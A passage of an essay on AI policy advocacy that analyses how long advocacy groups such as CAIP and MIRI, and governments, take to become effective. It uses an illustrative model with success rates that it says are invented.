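Scarce expertise, missing relationships and unfinished proposals determine t, so they are largely the same explanation of what latecomers lose as closed windows, though they are usually treated as rival explanations. CAIP had to teach people who understood AI how to lobby, and teach experienced lobbyists why AI might be dangerous. It met most of the congressional staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. At that rate, the fourth conversation with a staffer comes nine months after the first. A larger budget pays for meetings with more people, but doesn't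 make the same person available sooner.

A group can do some of these tasks at the same time, so t depends mainly on whichever task takes longest. If a group needs ten months to draft a bill and nineteen to build a team that legislators trust, halving the drafting time would not make it effective any sooner. In 2024, MIRI had experts and money but lacked policy staff and a detailed text. CAIP had a text by then but ran out of money just after completing its team. General advice to fund research, or to fund lobbying, would have helped only one of them.

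These shortages do harm besides delay, because a group can reach an open window and waste it. Suppose a hurried group, effective after three months, has a 50 per cent chance of making good use of a window, and a careful group, effective after twelve months, has a 75 per cent chance. With three years until the deadline, the hurried group's overall chance of success is 47 per cent (95 per cent of 50) and the careful group's is 61 per cent. With eighteen months, their chances are 44 and 45 per cent. The success rates are invented, but they show that nine months of preparation can be worth more than the windows missed in that time, and that this advantage disappears as the deadline approaches.

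Governments also have a t, the delay before they can act. Green-Lowe points out that if the United States decided tomorrow to halt advanced AI research, officials would not know who owned the chips or which models to count as advanced. They would first have to recruit technical staff, agree on standards and collect data, which he expects would take at least several months. A campaign could therefore win everything it asked for while the window was open, and the government could still fail to act before the deadline. Groups that train technical officials, or persuade a legislature to pay for them, shorten that delay even if they arrived too late to influence the law.
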